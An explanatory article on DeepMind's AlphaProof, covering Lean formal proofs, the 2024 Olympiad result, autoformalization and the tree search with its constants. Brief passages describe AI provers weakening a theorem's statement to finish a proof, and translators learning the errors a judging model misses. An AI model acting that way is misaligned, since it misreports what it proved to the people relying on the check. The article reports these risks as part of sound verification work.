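# AlphaProof: Reinforcement Learning in Lean and the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

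## Lean, the Olympiad and learning by search

AlphaProof is a program that finds mathematical proofs and writes them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Google DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning. The program attempted millions of problems, and each proof it found made it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that had worked. In July 2024 the company ran it on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for secondary-school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, which Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) places at the top end of the silver-medal range. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical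 Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as the first medal-level performance by an AI system and notes that it took several days of computation.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, for readers who can fill in the small gaps. A formal proof has no gaps. Its author writes both the statement and the argument in a language with exact rules, and a program checks that each step follows. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, dates Lean to 2013, when Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft Research; the current version, Lean 4, came out in 2021. Here is a complete Lean proof, adapted from one in Imperial College London's *Formalising Mathematics*, a set of course notes:

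```lean
example (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hab : A → B) : B := by
  apply hab
  exact ha
```

The first line is the statement. `A` and `B` are any two propositions, `ha` is the hypothesis that A is true, and `hab` is the hypothesis that A implies B. The proposition to prove, B, comes just before `:=`. The word `by` opens the proof, and at that point Lean can display the *proof state*, which consists of the goals still to be proved and the hypotheses available for each. Here the only goal is B, and the hypotheses are `ha` and `hab`. Each remaining line is a *tactic*, a command that changes the proof state. The first works backwards through the implication. Since A implies B, it is enough to prove A, so A becomes the new goal. The second supplies `ha`, which matches that goal exactly. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

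Most proofs branch. Faced with the goal "p and (q and p)", the tactic `apply And.intro` replaces it with two goals, "p" and "q and p", and the proof needs both. A tactic can also run without error but leave a goal that is impossible to prove. Lean's *Tactics*, a tutorial chapter, gives the example of 2 + 3 = 5, where the tactic `generalize` can replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x. The new goal, 2 + x = 5, is unprovable because it is false for most x. Lean's immediate response to a tactic therefore shows only whether the step was legal, and a prover needs another way to judge whether it was wise.

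While the tactics run, Lean builds a *proof term*, a full record of the argument in its underlying logic. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks that term. Tactics can be long, complicated programs with bugs, but the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* explains that a bug in a tactic cannot make a wrong proof pass and at worst causes a confusing error message. This makes Lean attractive for machine learning. Google DeepMind points out that models working in ordinary language can produce plausible steps that are wrong. A program that trains on its own output needs a way to exclude such steps, and the kernel does this automatically.

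The kernel guarantees that the proof proves the stated theorem, given the definitions and axioms in use. The axioms matter because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. Lean records the placeholder as an extra axiom, and a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, so `sorry` is easy to spot. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups AI-generated proofs that no person has reviewed with deliberately deceptive ones. For these it recommends a tool that compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

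None of these checks can establish that the formal statement is the one its author intended, so a person still has to read it. For example, someone translating an Olympiad problem into Lean might accidentally include two contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, and Lean's tutorial proves this general fact in three short tactics. A prover could "solve" the mistranslated problem the same way, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

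Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems maintained by volunteers, rather than starting from bare axioms. It became a separate project in 2017 and by 2025 held over two million lines of mathematics, according to Yao. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 220,675 theorems, 107,386 definitions and 588 contributors. A tactic can use any of those theorems by name. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest independent checker goes through the whole library in 63 seconds. Finding proofs takes much more computation, and Mathlib is a small dataset for training a neural network to do it. It consists mostly of general theorems and lemmas, with very few contest-style exercises.

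### The Olympiad

The IMO has run since 1959, and more than a hundred countries now send teams of up to six students under 20. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Solving them takes little advanced theory but a lot of ingenuity, and a solution must include a complete proof. Problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, are usually meant to be the hardest.

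Markers give each solution a whole number of points from zero to seven, so a perfect score is 42. The medal thresholds depend on the contestants' scores that year. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, no more than half of the contestants should receive medals unless two thirds of the jury agrees to more, and gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. In 2024 there were 609 contestants, and the IMO's *Results* list thresholds of 29 points for gold, 22 for silver and 16 for bronze. The gold threshold was 32 in 2023 and 35 in 2025.

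Partial credit can decide a medal. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024) show two British contestants who each solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 in full. One scored nothing on the remaining two problems and took silver with 28 points, while the other earned three points for incomplete work and took gold with 31. Lean gives no partial credit, because a proof either passes the kernel's check or fails it.

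### Reinforcement learning and AlphaZero

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by acting and receiving a reward, without being shown the right action at each step. The reward often comes only after a long series of choices, and the program has to work out which choices contributed to it. AlphaProof's approach to this problem comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaZero's three lead authors, later co-led AlphaProof.

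*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's single neural network as (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The network takes a position *s* and outputs a *policy* **p** and a *value* *v*. The policy assigns a probability to each possible move. The value estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

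Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. At every branching point it favours moves that the policy gives a high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. After many explorations, it counts how often it took each first move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, **π**, which is generally better than the network's initial probabilities because it takes into account what happened further down the tree.

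The program plays both sides of a game this way and records the final result *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the value estimate gets closer to the result. The second shrinks as the policy's probability for each move gets closer to the share of visits the search gave it. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. Suppose the policy gave a move a 10 per cent chance and the search spent 60 per cent of its visits there. Training on that result raises the move's probability, which improves the next search by letting it try the move sooner and look deeper.

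AlphaZero started from random play and knew only the rules. After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised Google chips generating games, it had overtaken Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version lost none of the 100 games in their match. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its learned judgement of which moves to consider made up for a search nearly a thousand times smaller.

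### Two differences between proving and chess

Much of this carries over to Lean. A proof state can be treated as the position, a tactic as the move, and a complete proof as the win. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) compared proving to Go and thought it would also allow something like self-play. Polu was more cautious in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, where he, Han and colleagues (2022) named two differences that make a direct transfer unlikely to work.

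One difficulty is that a prover has no opponent. A program that plays against itself always faces a player of its own strength, so it wins some games, loses others, and learns from both. The practice gets harder as the program improves. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, and if it is far too hard, every attempt fails and the program has no successful proof to learn from. Polu and colleagues argued that self-play is useful because it supplies graded practice, and that a large collection of statements of varied difficulty could do the same, even without proofs.

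They tested this on 5,600 machine-generated inequalities, controlling how many known inequalities each one combined. One system alternated between searching for proofs and training on those it found, while another only searched. The first eventually proved only six of the 800 inequalities at the highest level of difficulty, but the second proved none with any amount of search tried in the experiment. The training material included no proofs from that level.

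The other difference is the number of moves. A chess program can list the few dozen legal moves in a position, but a tactic can contain any mathematical expression, so a prover cannot list every possible tactic. To prove that some number x satisfies x + 2 = 8, a prover has to produce the 6. In a harder problem it may have to produce an unusual function, or an intermediate lemma that the statement does not mention. The search therefore usually draws a limited sample of tactics from a language model that writes them as text. This works only if the sample contains a useful tactic. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues observe in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that when every sampled tactic fails, the failures give no indication of where else to look.

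### Provers before AlphaProof

The first system in this line was GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020 for Metamath, an older formal language with much smaller proof steps than Lean's. Its language model proposed up to 32 steps for each goal, and the search pursued the most probable ones. It proved 56.22 per cent of a held-out set of theorems, against 21.16 per cent for the best earlier system, and the maintainers of the main Metamath library accepted some of its shorter proofs. In 2022 Polu and colleagues moved to Lean and used *expert iteration*, the alternation of search and training from the inequality experiment. Their best model proved 36.6 per cent of the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements drawn largely from school competitions. They reported that it could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps and remained very far from the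 best Olympiad students. Later that year Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used a tree search much closer to AlphaZero's. They had to adapt it because a chess player can concentrate on an opponent's most likely replies, while a prover must deal with every subgoal that a tactic creates. Their search therefore multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances of being proved, so a step that creates two subgoals with chances of 0.5 and 0.4 is worth 0.2. The system proved 41.0 per cent of the same test.

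These systems had few practice problems that increased gradually in difficulty. Polu and colleagues formalized 327 textbook and competition problems by hand, but their model proved only 100 of them, which they took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. They suggested that machine translation from ordinary mathematical language might one day provide more. AlphaProof's designers used this approach, starting with about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language.

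## Turning written problems into Lean statements

*Autoformalization* is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. AlphaProof's translator produced only the problem statements, and AlphaProof then searched for the proofs.

### What a translation can get wrong

A Lean statement *compiles* if Lean accepts it, which requires correct syntax, defined names and expressions of suitable types. It is *provable or disprovable* if either the statement or its negation has a proof. Contest problems nearly always have this property, although mathematicians know of a few statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. A statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the original problem. Lean can check whether a statement compiles and whether a proof or disproof is correct, but not whether the statement is faithful.

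Consider the exercise of proving that 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n² is always less than 1. This translation looks reasonable:

```lean
theorem sum_lt_one (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 2 n, 1 / k ^ 2 < 1 := by
  sorry
```

The second line adds up 1/k² for every whole number k from 2 to n. The statement compiles but is unfaithful to the original exercise. Because k is a natural number, Lean discards the remainder when it divides, so 1/2 is 0. Every term in the sum is therefore 0, and the theorem reduces to 0 < 1. Proving the original exercise takes more thought, such as noticing that each term 1/k² is smaller than 1/(k−1) − 1/k and that these differences add up to 1 − 1/n. Writing `(k : ℝ)` in the fraction fixes the translation by making Lean treat k as a real number.

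The same convention can also make a true statement false. For example, n/2 + n/2 = n, but when n is the natural number 3, Lean computes the left side as 1 + 1 = 2.

Other mistakes come from conditions that a human author left unstated. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes the matrices are invertible. Mathlib assigns an inverse to every square matrix, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the literal translation but does not contain the identity. Three mathematical reviewers disagreed about how faithful this translation was, scoring it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

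### From one million problems to 80 million statements

The translator was a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), Hubert told reporters that the team had fine-tuned it for this task, then used it to translate a million problem statements from English. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the AlphaProof article, gives a figure of 80 million Lean statements produced. Readers of the diagram that Google DeepMind published in 2024 had cited 100 million.

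Those readers wondered how one million problems could become 80 million formal statements, an average of 80 per problem. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, confirmed that the formal statements came from existing informal problems. Another participant reported Polu's guess that most of the extra statements were intermediate steps from human solutions. In the same discussion, Jason Rute summarised a talk by David Silver, one of AlphaProof's senior researchers, which suggested that the team had simply translated each problem in many different ways.

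Repetition helps because a language model can produce a different translation each time. If it had a 10 per cent chance of translating a problem faithfully and its mistakes were independent, 80 attempts would include at least one faithful version more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, since a model that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again, but several attempts still improve the odds. Training did not require anyone to identify the faithful version.

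The team also did not need to translate human solutions, because AlphaProof found its own proofs. Formalizing a proof is much more work than formalizing its statement, and can take months or even years, according to Scientific American. One participant in the forum discussion argued that steps from human solutions might even have done harm, by making the practice problems easier and tying the prover too closely to those steps.

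Problems written by people were still valuable. According to Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post that draws on a talk by Hubert, most Lean statements generated at random would probably be trivial. People write contest problems to be interesting and to suit many levels of ability. A million of them therefore come close to the large collection of varied difficulty that Polu and colleagues had wanted in 2022.

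### Learning from wrong translations

Many of the 80 million Lean statements did not accurately translate the original problems. "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations," Hubert told Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind's latest*. The main way was to let AlphaProof prove or disprove each statement.

To disprove a statement is to prove its negation. For example, the claim that n/2 + n/2 = n for every natural number n is false in Lean, where division of natural numbers rounds down. AlphaProof could prove the negation, that the equation fails for at least one n, by choosing n = 3 and having Lean do the arithmetic. This would give a correct theorem about division in Lean, whereas a prover that could only try to prove statements would waste all the time it spent on this one. Disproving false statements also gives the prover practice in finding and verifying counterexamples,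 which it needs for faithfully translated problems.

AlphaProof had no way to identify false statements in advance. Hubert and colleagues list a "disprove rate" of 50 per cent for the main training, which suggests that about half of the attempts tried to prove a statement's negation. They also gave disproved statements a weight of zero in the training schedule, so a bad translation took up little computation once AlphaProof had refuted it.

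Some mistranslated problems are still poor practice. The prover learns almost nothing from a problem that has been reduced to "0 is less than 1". Mistranslation also skews the mix of subjects. If the translator handles algebra well and combinatorics badly, the prover gets far fewer real combinatorics problems than real algebra problems, however many statements it attempts.

### How often the translator was right

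That imbalance probably existed. Hubert and colleagues tested the translator on fifty Olympiad problems and fifty from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. The Olympiad problems come from even-numbered years between 2000 and 2022 and exclude conventional geometry, which AlphaGeometry 2 handled. According to a secondary source, the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of their article, the translator succeeded on its first attempt for 60 per cent of the Olympiad problems, with 81.3 per cent in algebra and 76.9 per cent in number theory.

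These percentages match 13 of 16 algebra problems and 10 of 13 number theory problems. If 60 per cent means 30 of the 50, the translator got only 7 of the other 21 right. Those 21 are mostly combinatorics problems. Algebra problems are usually close to formulas already, but combinatorics problems often describe a game, a board or a procedure in everyday words, so the translator has to model the situation mathematically before it can state the question.

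The samples are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the gap between the subjects is large. This gap is one of several possible reasons for AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics.

### When the statement has to be right

In training, AlphaProof is rewarded for a correct proof even if the problem was mistranslated. In a contest, such a proof would earn no points, so people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. At the accuracy rates above, the automatic translator would have had only about an even chance of translating all three correctly on its first attempt.

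Producing many versions of each problem would not have solved this, because the first proof the prover found might well be for a version that a mistake had made easier. Someone would then have to compare that version with the original.

Experts make these mistakes too. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, wrote Lean versions of all the non-geometry problems on its shortlist. He warned in the forum discussion that a formal statement without a formal solution has a significant chance of containing mistakes, because many of them show up only when someone tries to write the proof. A prover can expose some of these mistakes. If it disproves the translation of a well-known theorem, the translation is almost certainly wrong, though a translation it proves could still be too weak.

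In research, a mistranslation may also be harder to notice, because there is often no official solution to compare with the proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation that omits the requirement that the set be nonempty is false, because the empty set has no point at which to attain a maximum. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19 per cent of a leading system's translations changed the meaning.

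*The Faithfulness Gap* also warns that such errors could spread through Mathlib as later proofs build on them. The kernel limits the damage because it rejects any proof of a false statement. But a true theorem can still mislead people if its name and description suggest a stronger result than it proves, and Lean cannot detect the error when someone cites the theorem for that stronger result.

The risk grows when one system writes both the statement and the proof, because changing the statement is often the easiest way to finish. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that forbid a model from using several versions of this shortcut, such as dropping part of the conclusion or choosing definitions that make the conclusion automatically true. The instructions say that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem," so if the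 faithful statement is too hard to prove, the model should leave the proof open with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### Better translators since AlphaProof

Translation had improved a great deal by 2026. Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 acceptably translated 20 per cent of the statements, and three models built for this task translated between 10 and 14 per cent. Two later general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each reached 83 per cent with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. These results are not directly comparable with the 60 per cent for AlphaProof's translator, because textbook theorems and Olympiad problems are difficult to translate in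 different ways.

GPT-5.2's main difficulty was writing Lean that compiled. When Zhang and colleagues gave it Lean's error messages and let it try again, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. They accepted 127 of these, up from 45, but the number that failed the faithfulness test also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until the error messages stop can end up with valid Lean that doesn't match the original problem. Among runs with access to error messages, 82.9 per cent of those that took one or two steps gave an acceptable translation, compared with 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Some of that difference is presumably because harder statements need more steps.

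In the version with the most tools, 67 translations compiled but failed the test. Human reviewers examined all of them and agreed that 54 were wrong. One of the 54 translated a theorem with a condition on every loop in a region, but it let the prover pick a convenient loop, so the condition always held.

The reviewers also checked Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, on a random sample of the same textbook statements. The majority judged 47 of its 59 translations faithful, about 80 per cent. This figure depends less on judgments by language models than the others do.

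### Checking the translations

As translators improve, a judge's mistakes matter more. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 translations that compiled, all by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and colleagues had two newer models review those rejections, and the review found real translation errors in only four. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes, and the rest involved textbook statements that were false or unclear.

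A short calculation shows why this happens. Let *e* be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are unfaithful, *f* the share of faithful statements that the judge wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of unfaithful statements that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Suppose the judge rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 30 per cent of all translations are wrong, 79 per cent of those it rejects are actually wrong. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the figure drops to 8 per cent, because there are so many faithful translations that the judge rejects more of them than wrong ones.

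The four errors do not establish how reliable the two newer translators are. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it assessed some of its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both translators may have seen the statements during training.

Language models are nevertheless the usual judges, since they are inexpensive to run and need no reference translation. *MathForm* (2026) uses one set of instructions for a judge that filters training data, rewards the translator during training and grades the final results. This is convenient, but if the judge regularly misses some kind of error, the translator can learn to make it, and the final grade will not reveal the problem. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the judge gives separate scores for several criteria, including whether the objects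 are the same, whether implications run in the right direction and whether assumptions have stayed assumptions. A low score on any critical point leads to rejection, even if the other scores are high.

Another approach is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this comparison as a reward for training a small model. The comparison can catch a missing hypothesis, but it could easily miss the division error in the sum of 1/k², because a model translating that Lean statement back into English would probably write "1/k²", as in the exercise.

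BEq avoids this weakness by searching for formal proofs that two Lean statements imply each other, which the kernel can check. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 183 pairs of accepted translations, each including one that an expert had confirmed, and it established equivalence for 113. The other pairs remained undecided, because failing to find a proof does not show that two statements differ. BEq also needs a trusted Lean statement, so a person still has to check that at least one version means what the problem says.

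## How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof treats proving a Lean statement as a one-player game in which proof states are positions and tactics are moves. It loses one point for each tactic, so a shorter proof scores higher. AlphaZero's games had no such penalty, so a win in 80 moves counted as much as a win in 30. The penalty lets AlphaProof compare two unfinished proofs by estimating how many more tactics each will take.

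AlphaProof can also undo any tactic, because it runs a single search from the original theorem and doesn't fix any step until it has a complete proof. A chess program, by contrast, has to play a move, wait for the reply and search again from the new position.

Google DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code, but Hubert and colleagues published the size of its network and the constants of its search. At least three groups have since built their own versions. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) and *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) rebuild the search for Lean. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols. These papers give the formulas that use AlphaProof's constants.

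### The prover network

AlphaProof's neural network, the *prover network*, proposes tactics and estimates how far a proof state is from a complete proof. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and has 3 billion parameters. (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) mistakenly gives 30 billion.) Its 18-layer encoder reads the proof state as text, and its 24-layer decoder then writes a tactic, one word or piece of a word at a time. The encoder has to read a state only once for the decoder to write six tactics in parallel. These tactics usually differ because the decoder picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.

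The network estimates value by assigning probabilities to 64 bins. In NanoProof, which copies this design in a 1-billion-parameter network, the bins stand for 1 to 64 remaining steps, and the estimate is their probability-weighted average. If the network assigns a 75 per cent chance to 4 steps and a 25 per cent chance to 12, the estimate is 6.

### One round of the search

The search builds a tree with the theorem at its root. Each round starts at the root and follows the most promising tactic at each explored state until it reaches an unexplored one. The network proposes six tactics for that state and estimates the number of steps remaining. Lean then runs the tactics. The program discards any that fail, perhaps because they name a theorem that does not exist, and adds the new proof states from the others to the tree. It then uses the new estimate to update the estimate for every state on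 the path back to the root. The rounds continue until the tree contains a complete proof or the program has used up its budget.

The network sometimes writes the same tactic more than once among its six samples. In one run of NanoProof, this left 32 per cent of states with fewer tactics to try. Kripner and Straka made the network vary the first word of its tactics, which raised the success rate by two percentage points in very short searches. In addition, 18 per cent of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path, as when one tactic swaps the sides of an equation and the next swaps them back. NanoProof discards these tactics as well as the duplicates.

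A proof found by the search still needs a final check. Kripner and Straka's program found 12 wrong proofs that Lean's interactive interface accepted because it did not run the kernel on each step. The kernel rejects such proofs, so both NanoProof and Wang and colleagues' system recheck every finished proof with it.

### When a tactic leaves several goals

Because a tactic can leave several subgoals, the tree has two kinds of node. At an *OR node*, the program chooses a tactic and needs only one that leads to a proof. At an *AND node*, it must prove every subgoal. The estimate for an OR node is an average over the rounds that have passed through it, so tactics that the search follows often count for more. The estimate for an AND node is that of its hardest unproved subgoal.

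In an invented example, tactic A leaves two subgoals that need 3 and 9 more steps, and tactic B leaves one that needs 7. Only the harder subgoal counts for A, so A comes to 10 steps including A itself. B comes to 8, so B is better.

AlphaProof thus scores a proof by the length of its longest branch, which can be much shorter than the total number of tactics. A third tactic that left four subgoals of 6 steps each would score only 7 and rank ahead of B, although the written proof would contain 25 tactics instead of 8. Kripner and Straka note that this rewards proofs that branch as much as possible. Lample and colleagues' earlier rule multiplies the subgoals' chances of success, so each additional subgoal counts against a tactic unless that subgoal is certain to be proved.

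Some subgoals cannot be proved separately because they share an unknown. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a tactic can introduce an unknown number *m* and leave the subgoals 2 ≤ *m* and *m* ≤ 5. Choosing *m* = 9 satisfies the first subgoal but makes the second false. NanoProof and the system by Wang and colleagues keep such subgoals together in one state until a tactic has given the unknown a value.

### Choosing which tactic to follow

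AlphaZero's preference for moves that are probable, successful or little tried comes from a formula. At each state it follows the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*c*(*s*) = *c*₁ + ln((*N*(*s*) + *c*₂ + 1) / *c*₂)

Here *s* is the current state, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value the search has found after playing *a*. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network's policy gives *a*. *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to *s*, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of those visits in which the search played *a*. Everything after the plus sign in the first line is an exploration bonus. It shrinks each time the program plays *a* and grows slowly while it plays other moves. The constant *c*₁ sets the initial size of the bonus, and *c*₂ controls how fast *c*(*s*) grows.

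*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, gives *c*₁ = 1.25 and *c*₂ = 19,652. AlphaProof uses 0.001 and 3,200.

AlphaProof also needs a different *Q*. The result of a game lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easy to weigh against a probability, but the number of steps left in a proof has no upper limit. Cosler and colleagues explain that AlphaProof handles this with an exponential. If *d* is the estimated cost of finishing the proof through tactic *a*, including *a* itself, then

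*Q*(*s*, *a*) = βᵈ⁻¹, with β = 0.99

A tactic that finishes the proof immediately scores 1, and each further step multiplies the score by 0.99. In the invented example, B scores 0.99⁷, or 0.932, and A scores 0.99⁹, or 0.914.

Gaps this small probably explain the tiny value of *c*₁. Suppose the program has visited a state 100 times and followed one tactic, with a *P* of 0.5, ten times. MuZero's constants would give the tactic a bonus of 0.57, far more than the difference between A and B. AlphaProof's constants give 0.015. If A and B had equal probabilities and their estimates didn't change, a program with these constants that had tried both would send about 93 of its first 100 visits to B.

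AlphaProof also evens out the probabilities *P* by applying a "temperature" τ of 200. According to Wang and colleagues, this amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A tactic that was 1,000 times as probable as another then has a weight only 3.5 per cent larger. The policy therefore influences the search mainly by determining which six tactics the program considers.

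AlphaProof has no results to average for a tactic it has not yet followed, so it gives the tactic a penalty of 32 steps, which lowers its value score by more than a quarter. So the program usually searches further along a line it has started before it turns to a new one.

At AND nodes AlphaProof reverses the value score to 1 − βᵈ⁻¹, where *d* is now the number of steps the subgoal needs, so that it tries the hardest subgoal first. A subgoal that needs 9 steps scores 0.077, and one that needs 3 scores 0.020. If the hard subgoal is impossible, AlphaProof has not wasted time on the easy one. It also multiplies the exploration bonus by 64 at these nodes so that it doesn't neglect the other subgoals for too long.

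Cosler and colleagues decided against starting with the hardest subgoal, because their system learns from proofs of individual subgoals as soon as it finds them, and this order delayed those proofs. Tamarin also has case splits in which solving any one case is enough, so for those it is best to start with the easiest.

The contribution of the value estimates is less clear. Reaper-1, a network of 1.7 billion parameters trained by Wang and colleagues, solved 195 of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F. When they replaced every value estimate with zero, it still solved 193, although its proofs were about one step longer on average. Sixteen times as many rounds per attempt also helped only a little, raising the number solved from 188 to 195. On these mostly school-level problems, suggesting good tactics seems to matter more than judging positions well. The estimates may matter more on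 harder problems, which need longer proofs.

### New tactics at promising states

The selection formula can only choose among tactics that the network has already written, so it doesn't help if none of the first six is good. DeepMind had already studied cases where a program cannot list all its options. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) changed MuZero to sample a few actions from its policy and search only among those. They used it to move a simulated human body with 56 separate controls. They also tested it on games whose moves a program can list, to measure how much performance is lost by sampling. Go has 362 possible moves, and a program that sampled 50 of them at each state played almost as well as one that considered them all. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, sampling three of the 18 actions was nearly enough, but sampling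 two was not. The paper suggested that a long search could sample additional actions at the states it visited most.

AlphaProof does this through *progressive sampling*. Let *M*(*s*) be the number of times that the network has already written a batch of tactics for state *s*. When the search passes through *s*, it asks for six more if

*M*(*s*) ≤ *C* · *N*(*s*)ᵅ

AlphaProof sets *C* to 0.01 and α to 0.6, which makes new batches rare. A state receives its second batch after 2,155 visits, its third after 6,840 and its fourth after 13,445. In the main training, a search could last at most 16,000 rounds, so even the original theorem received no more than 24 tactics. With the starting budget of 250 rounds, no state received more than its first six tactics. Progressive sampling was therefore useful mainly for problems that shorter attempts had failed to solve.

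The smaller systems have smaller budgets, and their settings call for new tactics much sooner:

| | AlphaProof | Reaper-1 | NanoProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest search, in rounds | 16,000 (main training) | 8,192 | 512 (final test) |
| Tactics per batch | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *C* | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| α | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Visits before the second batch | 2,155 | 148 | 47 |
| β | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
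| τ | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| *c*₁ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| *c*₂ | 3,200 | 3,200 | 200 |

### Step by step or all at once

The main alternative to this kind of search is to have a language model write a whole proof and then check it in Lean. If the proof fails, the model can read the error messages and try again. The model has to predict how each tactic will change the proof state as it writes, whereas AlphaProof gets the state from Lean after every step. But the model can plan the entire argument and reason in ordinary language before it writes any Lean.

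Whole-proof writing is also easier to set up, because a general-purpose model can do it without modification. A step-by-step prover needs a close connection to Lean and training data divided into single steps. To build NanoProof, Kripner and Straka converted Mathlib's proofs into trees of tactics, leaving out 9.5 per cent because they could not verify the converted versions.

Open systems of both kinds have done well on miniF2F. Wang and colleagues collected most of these results, which give the share of test problems that each system solved in at least one of 32 attempts:

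| System | Method | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | step by step | 1 billion | 50.8% (16 attempts) |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | whole proofs | 1.7 billion | 76.6% |
| Reaper-1 | step by step | 1.7 billion | 79.9% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | whole proofs | 4 billion | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | whole proofs | 7 billion | 75.6% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | step by step | 7 billion | 82.4% (cumulative) |
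| Goedel-Prover-V2 | whole proofs | 8 billion | 84.6% |

Reaper-1, the step-by-step prover, scored slightly higher than Kimina-Prover-RL, which also has 1.7 billion parameters. But Reaper-1 had help from a separate network of 8 billion parameters that picked out relevant theorems from Mathlib. When the better of two simple rule-based selectors replaced that network, Reaper-1 solved 75.8 per cent, just below Kimina-Prover-RL. NanoProof scored low because Kripner and Straka trained it from scratch, using by their estimate less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation, while its stronger competitors started from large pretrained models.

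The highest scores come from bigger systems. Kripner and Straka cite 99.6 per cent for Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs and relies heavily on Lean's feedback. A larger BFS-Prover-V2 reached 95.1 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, as its planner. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small model with a good search can match a large language model given the same computation.

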